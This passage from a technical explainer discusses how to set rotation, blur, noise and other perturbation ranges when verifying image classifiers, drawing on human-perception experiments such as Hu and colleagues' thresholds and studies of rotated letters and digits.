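| A different required answer | 6 | 9, "6 or 9", or "cannot tell" | 0 |
| Leave out 6s and 9s | No requirement | No requirement | 0 |

The simplest repair is to use one narrower range for all digits, which works with any verifier that handles rotation. The most easily confused pair of digits limits the width of that range, even if the other digits tolerate more rotation. *Learning to Transform for Generalizable Instance-wise Invariance* (Singhal, Esteves and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example, in which a network must label pictures of two cartoon characters as upright or upside down. When the training pictures are already rotated up to 90 degrees from their standard position, there is no gap between the two classes, and a method that learns one shared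 range learns a width of zero.

Narrowing the specification doesn't stop pages from arriving upside down. This repair is justified if something else prevents such pages or turns them upright, such as a feeder that accepts paper only one way round. The engineer should also check the new range with fresh images, because a range cut to remove the failures in one sample will show few failures when tested on that sample again.

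### Ranges for each class or image

Setting a separate rotation range for each class avoids restricting the range for 0 just because a rotated 6 can look like a 9. In *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs*, Mahan, Kvinge and Doster (2021) learned such ranges from data. They trained a network on images rotated at random within adjustable limits, and rewarded wider limits as long as classification errors stayed low.

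In one experiment, 6s and 9s were rotated by up to 45 degrees and all other digits by any angle. The method learned a range of about ±45 degrees for 6s and 9s and wider ranges for the rest. A comparison method with one shared range learned about ±120 degrees, which is far too wide for a 6. The ±45 degree range seems to recover the original limit, but it is also where 6s and 9s would begin to conflict. A training image already rotated by 45 degrees and then rotated by another 45 has moved 90 degrees, halfway from a 6 to a 9.

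Another experiment rotated most digits by up to 30, 45 or 60 degrees and left the 0s upright. Most of the learned ranges were wider than the variation in the training data, and those for 0, 1 and 8 were much wider. Natural slant in handwriting may account for some of the extra width. The reward for wide ranges is another likely cause, because the method keeps widening a range until errors rise, even if the data contain no such rotations. The range for 7 was unexpectedly small, and Mahan and colleagues could not explain why.

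Learned ranges can still reveal facts about the data. In unmodified photographs, the method learned little rotation for clocks, apparently because many of the pictures show clock towers. It learned more rotation than expected for the sea, which can look similar upside down. Class-specific ranges gave higher accuracy than the shared range in the first digit experiment (97.5% versus 96.9%), but lower accuracy in the second digit experiment and in both experiments on photographs.

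Choosing a range by class requires knowing the true class. For a proof about labelled test images, the engineer can look up each label and choose the range in advance, but a running system that tries to verify its answer to each new picture has no label to use. Mahan and colleagues use the network's first prediction to choose the range, but if the network misreads a 9 as a 0, the 9 gets the full-circle range meant for 0s.

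Class-specific ranges also have a more basic problem, which is that they don't change the inputs the network receives. A feeder that turns a page upside down turns the 6s along with the 0s. Stopping the range for 6s at 90 degrees makes the specification consistent, but the network will still receive upside-down 6s and will probably classify them as 9s. Class-specific ranges are more convincing when the conditions differ by class. For example, photographers often photograph spiders at odd angles but rarely photograph dogs upside down.

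Predicting a separate range for each image avoids having to know its class. Singhal and colleagues trained a network to predict suitable transformations from the image alone. On a dataset containing only the digits 0, 1, 5, 6 and 9, it learned to allow nearly any rotation for 0, 1 and 5, and about ±90 degrees for 6 and 9. Ideally the predicted range also shifts with the image's starting rotation, so a 6 already turned 40 degrees clockwise may turn another 50 degrees clockwise or 130 degrees counterclockwise. *Learning Instance-Specific Augmentations by Capturing Local Invariances* (2022) found that ranges for individual images reached almost to the true class boundary on the cartoon images, while a shared range reached only part of the way.

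These predicted ranges are useful suggestions but weak evidence for a specification. They depend on which labels are in the training data. If those labels also included a dash, the range for a 1 could no longer include a 90-degree rotation. The ranges also end roughly where a classifier begins to make errors, so using them to certify a similar classifier is close to circular. People should check the ends of a learned range as they would those of any other proposed range.

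### Changing the required answer

If an upside-down 6 counts as a 9 for the reader's purposes, the specification can require a 9. The engineer might require "6" up to 60 degrees, accept "6 or 9" between 60 and 120, and require "9" from 120 to 180, but would have to set the actual cut-offs from people's answers. The verifier can prove each piece separately, as it often does for wide ranges anyway.

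Lee, Hwang and Shin (2020) show in *Self-supervised Label Augmentation via Input Transformations* how much harder classification becomes if labels stay fixed under rotation. They trained a linear classifier, which uses a weighted sum of pixel values, to separate 6s from 9s. Its error rate was 0.2% on upright digits. When they added quarter and half turns but kept the original labels, the error rate rose to 13%. When they gave each digit a separate label for each rotation, it fell to 1.1%.

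Label conflicts may not explain the whole increase, because the linear classifier also had trouble separating rotated 4s from 9s. The 1.1% may also be optimistic, because in their main method Lee and colleagues give the classifier the rotation they applied before it chooses between the original labels. A real system could use this method only if it could detect which way up the page was, perhaps from a printed mark.

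It can be hard to train a network to change its answer when a transformation changes the label. In *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021), Huang, Halbe and colleagues trained networks on upright 6s and 9s together with upside-down copies whose labels they had swapped, then tested rotations of up to 60 degrees. Adding the copies alone made accuracy worse, even on upright digits. Pushing the network to give the same output for an image and its copy also failed, as expected, since their labels differ. A training penalty that made the network about equally accurate on the original and the copy, without requiring the same answer, worked better at large rotations.

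Accepting a set of labels is useful where people disagree about the right one. The verifier then has to prove that, at every setting, some label in the set scores higher than every label outside it. This is weaker than proving a single label, because a network allowed to answer 6 or 9 may switch between them as the setting changes. The weaker guarantee is good enough if a person will check the result, but it is useless for a traffic-light system if the set contains both red and green.

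If the network has a "cannot tell" output, the specification can require it for images with no correct label. *Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation* (2017) assumes that transformations are unlikely to turn one class into another but can leave an image in no class. The paper reports a search for sequences of changes that would turn small colour photographs into other classes. The results rarely looked like the intended class and often no longer looked like normal images. For photographs, unreadable images may therefore be a more common problem than swapped labels. The specification should accept "cannot tell" only where people cannot tell either, because otherwise a network could pass by giving that answer for every image.

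### Leaving inputs out

Excluding the affected images makes sense if they fall outside the system's task, as letters do for a digit reader. Excluding all 6s and 9s from the example would be much harder to defend, because it removes the requirement even for a tilt of 5 degrees. A narrower exclusion, such as 6s and 9s turned by more than 60 degrees, would keep most of the reasonable requirements.

Exclusions can also inflate the results. If an engineer leaves out 20 of 100 test images and certifies 76 of the remaining 80, the certified accuracy is 95%, but the proofs cover only 76% of the original test set. Anyone judging the claim needs both figures. The engineer should also set the exclusion rule before running the verifier, since it would otherwise be easy to call failed images ambiguous and exclude them.

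## How much brightness, blur and noise people tolerate

Experimenters can choose an initial range for photometric changes by showing people pictures with varying amounts of blur, noise or frost and finding the amount at which their answers begin to get worse. Everything below that amount is the human-tolerated range. Relabelling images from the ends of the range can then show that it is too wide.

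In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2022) measured the ranges people tolerate for eight kinds of image change. They used the results to define a requirement that a change to a picture should not affect the system's decision if it does not affect a person's.

In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) tried to set a limit without participants by using VSNR, a formula that estimates whether a person would notice a change. For one street scene, the formula rated random noise as invisible up to a variance of 0.067, but the object detector YOLO v4 mistook a sign for a traffic light at a variance of just 0.001. The detector's error looks genuine, but the limit is doubtful, so asking people is safer. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.067 means that a typical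 pixel changes by about 0.26, or 66 levels out of 255, which anyone would notice.

### From a hazard list to eight changes

Hu and colleagues chose their image changes using CV-HAZOP, a checklist of things that can go wrong when a computer interprets a picture. Each entry lists a place in the process (the light source, the medium the light travels through, the object, the camera or the algorithm), one of its properties, and a guide word for how that property departs from normal. Entry 1018, for example, concerns the camera's focus, and the matching image change is defocus blur.

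The full list has 1,470 entries. Hu and colleagues removed those about the algorithm, the number of cameras and changes over time, because altering a single picture cannot represent them. That left 954. They then compared 50 image changes from two software collections with the list, and 45 matched an entry. Of these, 31 could vary continuously in strength. Several of the 31 matched the same entry, so they kept one per entry, which left eight: contrast, brightness, defocus blur, frost, random (Gaussian) noise, JPEG compression, and two kinds of colour change.

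The checklist did little to narrow the selection, since 90% of the available image changes passed. It is more useful for finding hazards that no available change represents, and there seem to be hundreds of those. It also doesn't show how strong a hazard can be. An entry about focus shows that blur can be dangerous, but an engineer still needs to know how badly a particular lens can lose focus.

### Scoring how much a picture has changed

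A parameter such as a brightness shift is a poor guide to what people can see, because brightening a dark picture can reveal an object while brightening a bright one can hide it. Hu and colleagues therefore describe each change with a visual-change score, Δv. It uses Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much information a person could extract from the altered picture as a share of what they could extract from the original. The score is

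Δv = 1 - VIF,

with two exceptions. It is 0 if VIF is above 1, which means that the change has made the picture clearer, and it is 0 if VSNR rates the change as invisible. A score of 1 means that all the visual information has gone.

VIF separates a picture into patterns of different sizes and treats any change as a loss of contrast plus some added noise. It represents the limits of eyesight as a little more noise. For a single pattern, the calculation reduces to

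VIF = log(1 + g²s/(v + n)) / log(1 + s/n),

where s is the variance of the pattern, g is the share of contrast that remains, v is the variance of the added noise, and n is the variance of the noise that stands for eyesight. Suppose s is 63 times n. With logarithms to base 2, the lower line is log 64 = 6. Halving the contrast makes the upper line log 16.75 = 4.07, so VIF is 0.68 and Δv is 0.32. Keeping the contrast but adding noise with v = 8n makes it log 8 = 3, so Δv is 0.5.

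The score measures very different changes on one scale. On a poster about the work, Hu and colleagues present a frosted picture scoring 0.71 as reasonably changed and one scoring 0.96 as unrecognisable.

The score applies only to changes that behave like lost contrast and added noise, which excludes rotation. Adding the same amount to every pixel doesn't change the differences between pixels, so a uniform brightness shift should score close to zero until pixel values start to clip. The score also measures change across the whole image, so a patch of frost over one distant pedestrian would barely raise it, although that patch may matter more to a driver than light frost everywhere else.

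### Car or not car in a fifth of a second

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask of random noise that interrupts further processing in the brain. Participants then chose between "car" and "not car". They had to pass a qualification test and attention checks, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture.

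*Obtaining Human Experiment Data*, a supplement to the paper, explains that for each of the eight changes, the experimenters drew 1,000 strengths at random and had five people judge each one. That gave 40,000 answers about altered ImageNet pictures. They collected another 40,000 about the originals, for a total of about 40 answers per participant. A smaller experiment repeated four of the changes on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are tiny and look blurred even before they are altered.

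Hu and colleagues then sorted the altered pictures by Δv into equal intervals and smoothed the results. In each interval, they tested whether people did worse than on the originals. For each type of change, they set an accuracy threshold, where people's answers become less often correct, and a consistency threshold, where answers about an altered picture less often match answers about its original. For consistency, they compared each interval with the 5% of pictures that had the smallest changes, because people don't always agree even on nearly identical pictures.

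The preprint sets the threshold at the first interval where the test's probability is at least 0.05, which is almost certainly a slip for "below 0.05". In an ordinary significance test, a probability below 0.05 indicates a real drop, so the rule as printed would usually stop at the first interval, where almost nothing has changed. The reported thresholds are far higher than that. The preprint also describes them elsewhere as the points where performance drops significantly, and *Reliability Requirements*, a supplement to the group's later work, describes the test in the same way.

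Even with that correction, the rule returns the upper end of the interval in which people already perform worse. Anyone repeating the experiment should use the lower end.

### The thresholds

| Change | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: consistency | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | Not tested | Not tested |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
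| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Shifts in red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | Not tested | Not tested |

The brightness thresholds for ImageNet are uncertain. The preprint's table gives 0.87 for both accuracy and consistency, but its text gives 0.8 for accuracy and 0.86 for consistency. The 0.07 difference in the accuracy threshold is large enough to matter, so anyone who needs that threshold should recompute it from the answers that Hu and colleagues released.

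Most of the thresholds are very high. By the VIF estimate, people could still tell whether a picture contained a car when blur had removed 98% of the visual information. The threshold also depends on the question, because a blurred outline is enough to detect a car but would not be enough to tell a taxi from a police car or to read a number plate.

The results for contrast are hard to explain. On ImageNet, people stayed equally accurate up to 0.77, yet their consistency fell at 0.28. With only two possible answers, a mismatch means that one was wrong. If people are right 95% of the time both before and after the change, at least 90% of their answers must match, so consistency can't fall much while accuracy holds. On CIFAR-10 the order reversed, with accuracy falling at 0.63 and consistency at 0.86. The comparison group for consistency also has only about 50 of the 1,000 pictures. The 0.28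 figure may well be noise, and it would be unwise to base a specification on it.

Thresholds do not transfer between the two datasets. The threshold for JPEG compression falls from 0.94 to 0.60, and the threshold for frost falls from 0.84 to 0.61. Hu and colleagues say that each threshold applies only to one task and one kind of picture. They would reuse a threshold for other road scenes from the same region, taken by cameras of the same resolution and quality, but not for a different camera. The frost threshold of 0.84 therefore does not apply to a car's windscreen camera.

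They tested reuse within ImageNet by drawing two random subsets, each with 60% of the pictures, and found that the subsets' curves agreed with the curve from the full set. This is weak support, because each subset was part of the full set. Comparing two halves with no pictures in common would have been a better test.

### How brief views and forced answers move the limit

People who can look at a picture for several seconds will recognise some that they would miss in a fifth of a second. Hu and colleagues used short views to make the comparison with a network fairer, since a long look lets the brain process a picture repeatedly. The resulting limits are cautious, because the true label probably still applies somewhat beyond them. A range based on them is therefore less likely to include pictures for which the required answer is wrong, but it may leave out pictures that an attentive driver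 could recognise.

The forced choice has the opposite effect. A person who sees only grey still has to answer "car" or "not car" and will be right about half the time. If a change makes 10% of the pictures unreadable, measured accuracy falls by only about five percentage points, whereas a "cannot tell" option would have shown the whole loss.

The participants also used their own screens and chose their own viewing distance. That probably matters little for JPEG compression, but a dim screen or a sunny room could easily change the limits for brightness and contrast.

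### Fewer participants, wider range

A drawback of using a significance test to set the limit is that testing fewer people tends to give a wider range. The limit depends on detecting a drop in people's performance, and a small experiment cannot reliably detect a small drop.

Suppose people are right about 95% of the original pictures. Hu and colleagues do not say how many intervals they used, but with 40, each would contain about 25 pictures and, at five answers each, 125 answers. The test would then detect a loss only if accuracy in the interval fell to about 91%. With one answer per picture, or 25 answers, accuracy would have to fall to 84%. With 1,250 answers, a fall to 94% would be enough. If true accuracy stayed at 95% up to a Δv of 0.7 and then fell in a straight line to 50% at 1, the measured threshold would be about 0.71 with 1,250 answers per interval, 0.73 with 125 and 0.77 with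 25.

The procedure can also stop too early, because the test has up to a 5% chance of a false alarm at each interval. If 28 intervals come before the real loss, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 76%, although smoothing the results first should reduce it. A false alarm is another possible explanation for the odd 0.28.

A better method is to decide in advance how large a loss of accuracy is acceptable and extend the range only while the data rule out a larger one. A small experiment then gives a narrow range, so the engineer has a reason to test more people. If the acceptable loss is two percentage points, each interval needs about 730 answers for an 80% chance of passing when people's accuracy has not fallen at all. As with relabelling, most of the extra answers should come from new pictures.

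### The average and the single picture

A verifier proves a property of one picture at a time, while a human-tolerated range describes an average over many. Suppose an interval contains 25 pictures that people normally label correctly 95% of the time, and one of them becomes completely unreadable. Its five raters guess, and accuracy in the interval falls to about 93%, a drop the test would usually miss. A range can therefore pass even though 4% of its pictures near the limit have lost their labels, and a specification over that range would still require the original answer for those pictures.

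This is a reason to use the threshold as a first proposal. The engineer can apply the change at the threshold to the actual test pictures, have people relabel them, and lower the limit for any picture the relabelers cannot read.

Hu and colleagues' accuracy requirement for networks is also an average, comparing accuracy on altered pictures throughout the range with accuracy on the originals. Their consistency requirement, which needs no labels, averages how often the network gives an altered picture the same answer as the original. They recommend using both because a network can pass the consistency requirement by repeating its wrong answers, and can pass the accuracy requirement by being right equally often but about different pictures. A network that meets both can still miss a particular car at a particular strength of frost.

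### Why none of the 13 networks passed

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers against their requirements, and none passed with 95% confidence, though the test was very hard to pass.

The network has to show that its accuracy does not drop. The tester estimates the average drop, adds 1.645 times the standard deviation of the estimate, and passes the network only if the total is zero or less. For ResNet50, a common image classifier, under Gaussian noise, the drop was 0.0045 and the standard deviation 0.0061, so the total was

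0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145.

To pass with that standard deviation, the network would have had to be a full percentage point more accurate on the noisy pictures than on the clean ones. It was already right about 99.53% of the clean pictures, so even a perfect score on the noisy ones would have added only 0.47 points. (A perfect score would also have reduced the standard deviation, but probably not by enough.)

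People are counted as tolerating a change unless an experiment proves that it makes them perform worse, whereas a network is counted as failing unless an experiment proves that its performance has not dropped. People would probably fail the networks' test somewhere within the range they are counted as tolerating.

The sizes of the drops are more informative than the verdicts. The networks trained on ImageNet lost about half a percentage point or less, and a few were slightly more consistent than required. Several networks trained on CIFAR-10 lost much more. One, RLAT, fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed, which is a real weakness. But the small losses on ImageNet may make those networks look better than they are. Only about ten of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are cars, so if the test pictures were an ordinary sample, a network that never answered "car" would have scored about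 99%.

The requirement also differs from the principle in the paper's title, because it compares each network with its own performance on clean pictures, not with people's performance. In an example that Hu and colleagues use to explain the definition, ResNet50 passes because it correctly classifies a third of the clean pictures and a third of the brightened ones. A network whose accuracy dropped from 99% to 97% would fail, even if people were only 95% accurate.

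### The larger experiment of 2024

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale and compared networks with people directly. They tested 14 kinds of change on 7,718 people and collected about 70,000 answers about altered pictures and 50,000 about originals. The pictures again appeared for 200 milliseconds, but participants now chose among 16 categories. A guess is therefore right only about 6% of the time, so guessing hides much less of the loss. The score no longer uses VSNR, only VIF.

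People's accuracy fell slowly at first and then quickly after a turning point, which came at a different Δv for different changes. The turning point is a natural place to end a range. The slow decline before it is another problem for the significance test, because a large enough experiment would detect it and put the threshold near zero. But some of that decline may come from the method, because Shen and colleagues fitted curves that could not rise.

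Shen and colleagues also examined ImageNet-C, a widely used set of altered ImageNet pictures with five fixed strengths for each kind of change. They divided the Δv scale into equal intervals and counted an interval as covered if it contained at least 20 pictures. ImageNet-C covered 59% of the scale for brightness, 44% for frost and for Gaussian noise, and 33% for motion blur. It had almost no pictures below 0.5 for Gaussian noise and none above 0.8 for defocus blur, although people in the 2022 experiment could still recognise cars at much higher levels of blur. When Shen and colleagues drew strengths at random instead, they covered at least 87% of the scale for seven of the nine changes they compared, but only 59% and 64% for the other two, both kinds of noise.

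A high score on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence that a network can handle every distorted image that people can still recognize. Hu and colleagues had found a similar problem with the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. RLAT ranked first of seven networks for JPEG compression on that benchmark, but fifth when they tested accuracy over the whole range of compression that people tolerate.

The curves for four kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable, and so were those for five kinds of blur (ordinary, median, Gaussian, glass and defocus). Motion blur, brightness, frost and the two colour changes each had a different curve. Shen and colleagues suggest measuring one member of each group and reusing the result for the others. To find such groups quickly, they show people pairs of altered pictures and ask whether the same kind of change produced both. This took about five minutes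 for a pair of changes, compared with about five and a half hours for the full experiment. The groups are plausible, but failing to find a difference does not prove that two curves are the same.

Networks reacted differently to Gaussian and uniform noise above a Δv of about 0.8, even though people did not. An engineer could reasonably use the same threshold for both types of noise, but would still need a separate proof for each.

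### How networks compared with people

Shen and colleagues scored 21 networks from 0 to 1 by the share of people's average accuracy, over the whole Δv scale, that each could match. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.635 for median blur. Its accuracy averaged 53%, which implies about 84% for people. Further training on about 12,000 suitably altered pictures raised its average to 69%. In 2022, Hu and colleagues had conceded that human performance might look too hard for networks to match, and left to future work whether training over the full range would help. The improvement partly answers that question.

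No network fully matched people's accuracy on any of the 14 changes. The gap was largest for blur, while the best networks came close on noise. Under Gaussian noise, three networks (DINOv2 and versions of DeiT and ConvNeXt) matched people's consistency over the whole scale, and were more accurate than people above a Δv of 0.85.

The newest networks in this comparison date from 2023. Image models have improved greatly since then, so the gap may have narrowed or closed, and these figures don't represent the state of the art in 2026. The human thresholds will go out of date much more slowly. Shen and colleagues released the human answers and the code, so it would be easy to test current models.

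Artificial changes may also differ from real weather. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, note that simple artificial corruptions often fail to capture real-world conditions. A threshold for frost drawn onto an image applies to frost on a real windscreen only if both hide the same things.

### Three assessors and a road

Most teams will not recruit thousands of people, but they can judge the limits themselves with much less effort. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) did this in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, the first study with *PerturbationDrive*, a tool for testing driver-assistance systems. They increased each change until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps.

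*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) used a stricter procedure. Three assessors each independently increased the change until a person could no longer confidently tell from the picture what the driver should do. Their agreement set the limit, and the maximum strength is just below it.

The new criterion is better than "car or not car" for this purpose because it concerns the decision the system has to make. A driver may recognise a car through heavy frost but be unable to see where the lane goes. An engineer setting a range for a steering network should copy this criterion.

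Three assessors are too few. If three randomly chosen people can all read a scene, as many as 63% of the population might still be unable to, by the same calculation that gave a 1% limit for 300 samples. The real share is surely smaller, but a test with three people cannot show that. Increasing the fog gradually probably also makes the fog limit too generous. Someone who has watched a clear road fade into fog already knows where the road goes and will keep "seeing" it for longer than someone who meets the foggy picture first. Starting with the strongest fog and reducing it, or showing each assessor new scenes, would avoid this.

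The assessors set limits only for changes to single frames. For moving rain, snow and glare, the strongest setting is a fully opaque overlay, whether or not anyone could drive using the resulting images.

These shortcomings, like those of Engstrom and colleagues' 30-degree limit, matter less in a search for errors than in a proof. The three assessors' limit is a sensible starting point for a proof, but it still needs a relabelling check.

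### Whether people are the right standard

The principle fits best where the correct label is whatever people read. A handwritten 6 that nobody can read has no label beyond what its writer intended, and a postal service could not reasonably expect a machine to read it. In such cases, the range people tolerate and the range that preserves the label end at the same point, apart from differences between individual pictures.

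Human tolerance is also a suitable standard where a system takes over a person's job. Hu and colleagues argue that a system which automates a human task should at least cope with changes that do not affect people. This is persuasive for driving, because road signs, brake lights and lane markings are made for human eyes. If an automated car crashes in light frost and any driver would have seen the other car, that is strong evidence that the system was not good enough.

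A range based on human perception is a poor fit when the true label doesn't depend on what people can see. A car hidden by fog is still a car, and hitting it does just as much damage. If the range stops where people stop seeing, the specification does not test the network in the conditions where a collision may be most likely. Similarly, in medicine, a biopsy can show whether a shadow on a scan is cancer, and a network is valuable when it finds tumours that doctors miss.

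One fair reply is that the principle sets only a minimum, requiring the system to see whatever people can see and leaving other cases open. Read this way, the principle still works as a safety requirement, but the human limit alone cannot justify ending the range. Beyond that limit, the specification needs a different requirement, such as a "cannot see" output that makes the car slow down, as a careful driver would.

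The three networks that outperformed people in heavy noise show that people lose sight of an object before the picture loses all trace of it. Another reply, that nobody can expect a network to detect what the picture does not contain, is therefore right for a plain grey image but not for every picture in which people see nothing. Where a better source of truth exists, such as a radar reading or the simulator's record of where the cars are, an engineer can label pictures that no person could label by eye. The range can then extend past the limit of human sight, to the worst visibility in which the system is meant to operate.

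Whoever writes the specification also has to choose which people to compare the system with. An average paid volunteer who sees an image for a fifth of a second is a low standard for a system that reads X-rays, which should be compared with a radiologist who has several minutes. For driving, even an attentive human may be too low a standard, since people crash in fog. The measured threshold is still useful in both cases, because a network that fails on images the volunteers can recognize that quickly is clearly not ready.

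## How much rotation people tolerate

Because the visual-change score does not apply to rotation, the thresholds for blur and frost cannot be converted into rotation angles. Shen and colleagues leave a comparable measure for geometric changes to future research.

Psychologists have studied tilted letters and objects for more than a century, but they have mostly measured how quickly people respond. Someone who needs an extra tenth of a second to recognise an upside-down clock still recognises it, so only wrong answers are evidence that the true label has changed.

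### Slow answers and wrong answers

In *Decisions about identity and orientation of rotated letters and digits* (Corballis, Zbrodoff and colleagues, 1978), eight students named the characters G, J, R, 2, 5 and 7 as fast as they could. Each character appeared for one second at one of six angles, spaced 60 degrees apart, and half the time as a mirror image. No student made more than three mistakes in 144 trials, an error rate of at most about 2%. Tilt measurably slowed the students only for mirrored characters, and only in the first half of the session. In a second experiment, six students watched for one particular character. They made mistakes on 1.94% of trials, with no obvious link to the angle.

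This set of characters was easy because it contained no pair like 6 and 9, and because the students had seen all six characters beforehand and could rule out every other letter and digit. A 7 turned about 25 degrees anticlockwise has an upright stem with a stroke sloping down from its top, much like a handwritten 1. A student who knew that the set had no 1 would still call it a 7, but a reader expecting any digit might not. The steps of 60 degrees also skip the angle at which a 7 looks most like a 1.

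Objects give a similar result. In three experiments, Jolicoeur (1985), in *The time to name disoriented natural objects*, had students name drawings of objects and animals. In the first round of trials with watercolours, they took 129 milliseconds longer when the drawing was upside down. With outline drawings they took 280 milliseconds longer at 120 degrees than upright. Their error rates hardly moved:

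| Clockwise turn | Watercolours, 16 people | Outlines, 12 people | Outlines, 36 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5.0% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| 60° | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| 120° | 3.6% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 180° | 4.7% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| 240° | 4.3% | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| 300° | 3.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |

Jolicoeur counted hesitations as errors, so people misnamed even fewer drawings than these figures suggest. But the averages probably overstate how well people recognise unfamiliar drawings at an angle, because each person saw the same drawings several times at different angles. Someone who had recognised a drawing upright could remember it when it came back upside down. Error rates for first viewings alone would be better evidence.

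Rotation slows recognition, so it causes errors when people have too little time. Jolicoeur describes a 1984 experiment he ran with Landau, in which people saw one of 12 characters very briefly, followed by a masking pattern. Their error rate rose linearly with the tilt. The brief views that Hu and colleagues used for blur would therefore be a poor choice for rotation. Rotation destroys almost no detail, so a limit measured at a fifth of a second would mostly reflect how long people need to recognize the image, whereas looking longer at a blurred image recovers only some of the lost detail.

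Koriat and Norman (1989) note that tilt makes little difference to identifying a single character but greatly impairs the reading of words and sentences. In *Investigating the Impact of Presentation Format on Reading Ability* (2025), a case study of a patient with a degenerative brain disease, the patient read words well at 50 degrees and badly at 90. Earlier work suggests that healthy readers abandon their usual way of reading beyond about 60 degrees, though they may still read the words correctly, only more slowly. Anyone setting a range for a system that reads whole lines of text would need errors measured on lines of text.

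### Letters that turn into other letters

The letters b, d, p and q are a harder test, because a half turn changes b into q and d into p. In *Orientation of letters and errors in their recognition* (Kolers and Perkins, 1969), ten students read aloud from pages of scrambled letters. They could not guess letters from the meaning, but every letter on a page was transformed the same way.

A b on an upside-down page looks exactly like a q, but the students called it "q" only 2 to 4% of the time and gave the intended answer, "b", roughly 70 to 80% of the time. They did about as well with d and p. Their most common mistake with b was "d", its mirror image. Evidently they kept track of the page's orientation, probably with help from letters such as k and r, which are recognisable at any angle. The less obvious pair n and u also caused confusion.

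The correct label for an upside-down 6 depends on how much of the page the system receives. If the number 4,726 is upside down, a reader can tell from the 4, the 7 and the 2 which way up the page is, and so that the last digit is a 6. The number 86 offers no such clue, because it reads as 98 upside down. If the software crops each digit before classifying it, the label has to be whatever a person would read in the crop. A specification for a network that reads whole numbers could reasonably allow a wider range of rotations for most numbers.

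### Which way people take as up

Researchers who study balance use the letters p and d to find which direction a person perceives as up. At some angle between upright and upside down, people are equally likely to report either letter. In *How Much Gravity Is Needed to Establish the Perceptual Upright?*, Harris, Herpers and colleagues (2014) searched for that angle on both sides, showing one letter at a time for half a second. They took the direction midway between the two angles as the viewer's upright.

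They report the midpoint but not how far the switches lie from it. By symmetry, that distance should be 90 degrees, since a p on its side is as far from an upright p as from an upright d. But someone who tends to answer "p" when unsure would switch later on both sides, which would leave the midpoint unchanged.

The midpoint between p and d shifts with the tilt of the surrounding scene. Ten volunteers sat upright and viewed the letter against a scene tilted 112 degrees to the left or right. The orientation they perceived as upright differed by an average of 19 degrees between the two scenes. If the effect is the same size on each side, people would start to see p as d at about 100 degrees when the letter turns in the same direction as the scene, and at about 80 degrees when it turns in the opposite direction.

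A simple model accounts for these shifts by adding three arrows, one each for the viewer's body, gravity and the visible scene. Each arrow points in the direction that its cue indicates is up, and its length is the weight of that cue. *Neutral buoyancy and the static perception of upright* (Jenkin, Jenkin and colleagues, 2023) gives typical weights of 54% for the body, 25% for vision and 21% for gravity. The 2014 volunteers relied less on vision, with a weight of 14%.

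In a semantic perturbation, the whole picture usually turns, so any scenery turns along with the letter. For a viewer sitting upright, the model then puts the switch at the angle θ where

v + (1 - v)·cos θ = 0,

with v as the weight of vision. That gives about 109 degrees for a weight of 25% and 99 degrees for 14%. A letter on a blank background provides no visual cue, so v is zero and the switch stays at 90 degrees. These angles are predictions and not measurements, and they assume that the viewer favours neither letter.

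People also differ widely in how they judge which way is up. Jenkin and colleagues describe some participants as dominated by gravity and others by the direction of their own bodies. Two raters could disagree about the same sideways letter because one is sitting at a desk and the other is lying on a sofa.

Some published angles mark where a tilted letter takes longer to judge, not where its label changes. Hock and Tromley (1978), in *Mental rotation and perceptual uprightness*, asked nine people whether tilted letters were normal or mirror-reversed. In their model, a letter still seems upright as long as its usual top is still its highest point. A perfectly round G stops meeting this condition by 36 degrees, an F between 36 and 72, and a tall L between 72 and 108. Beyond those angles, people have to turn the letter in their heads before answering, which takes time. They still answered correctly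 most of the time, with errors rising from 3.4% for upright letters to 11.8% for upside-down ones.

### People and networks on turned objects

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, rendered 51 objects upright and turned in three dimensions. People chose between two names for each picture. With no time limit, they took 2 seconds on average and chose correctly for 98.9% of the turned objects, though they had already glimpsed the same pictures, which may have helped a little. They chose correctly for 88.4% when the pictures were shown for 150 milliseconds, and 69.8% at 40 milliseconds. Since guessing gives 50%, people probably recognised only about 40% of the objects in the shortest views.

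*Typical viewpoints of objects are better detected than atypical ones* (2022) reports a smaller loss with brief views, from 86% for typical viewpoints to 79% for unusual ones. Both experiments turned objects in depth, which hides some parts and reveals others. Turning a flat picture does neither, so people should find it easier, but neither experiment shows how far a flat picture can be turned before people struggle.

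The best of the five image classifiers that Ollikka and colleagues tested scored 70.1% on the turned objects. The comparison with people was somewhat unfair to the networks, because the researchers chose nearly half of the turned poses from ones that another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified. On the poses that EfficientNet classified correctly, people were right almost every time and the best classifier scored 82%. By 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which handles text as well as images, came close to human accuracy on all the turned objects, with a score of 97.7%.

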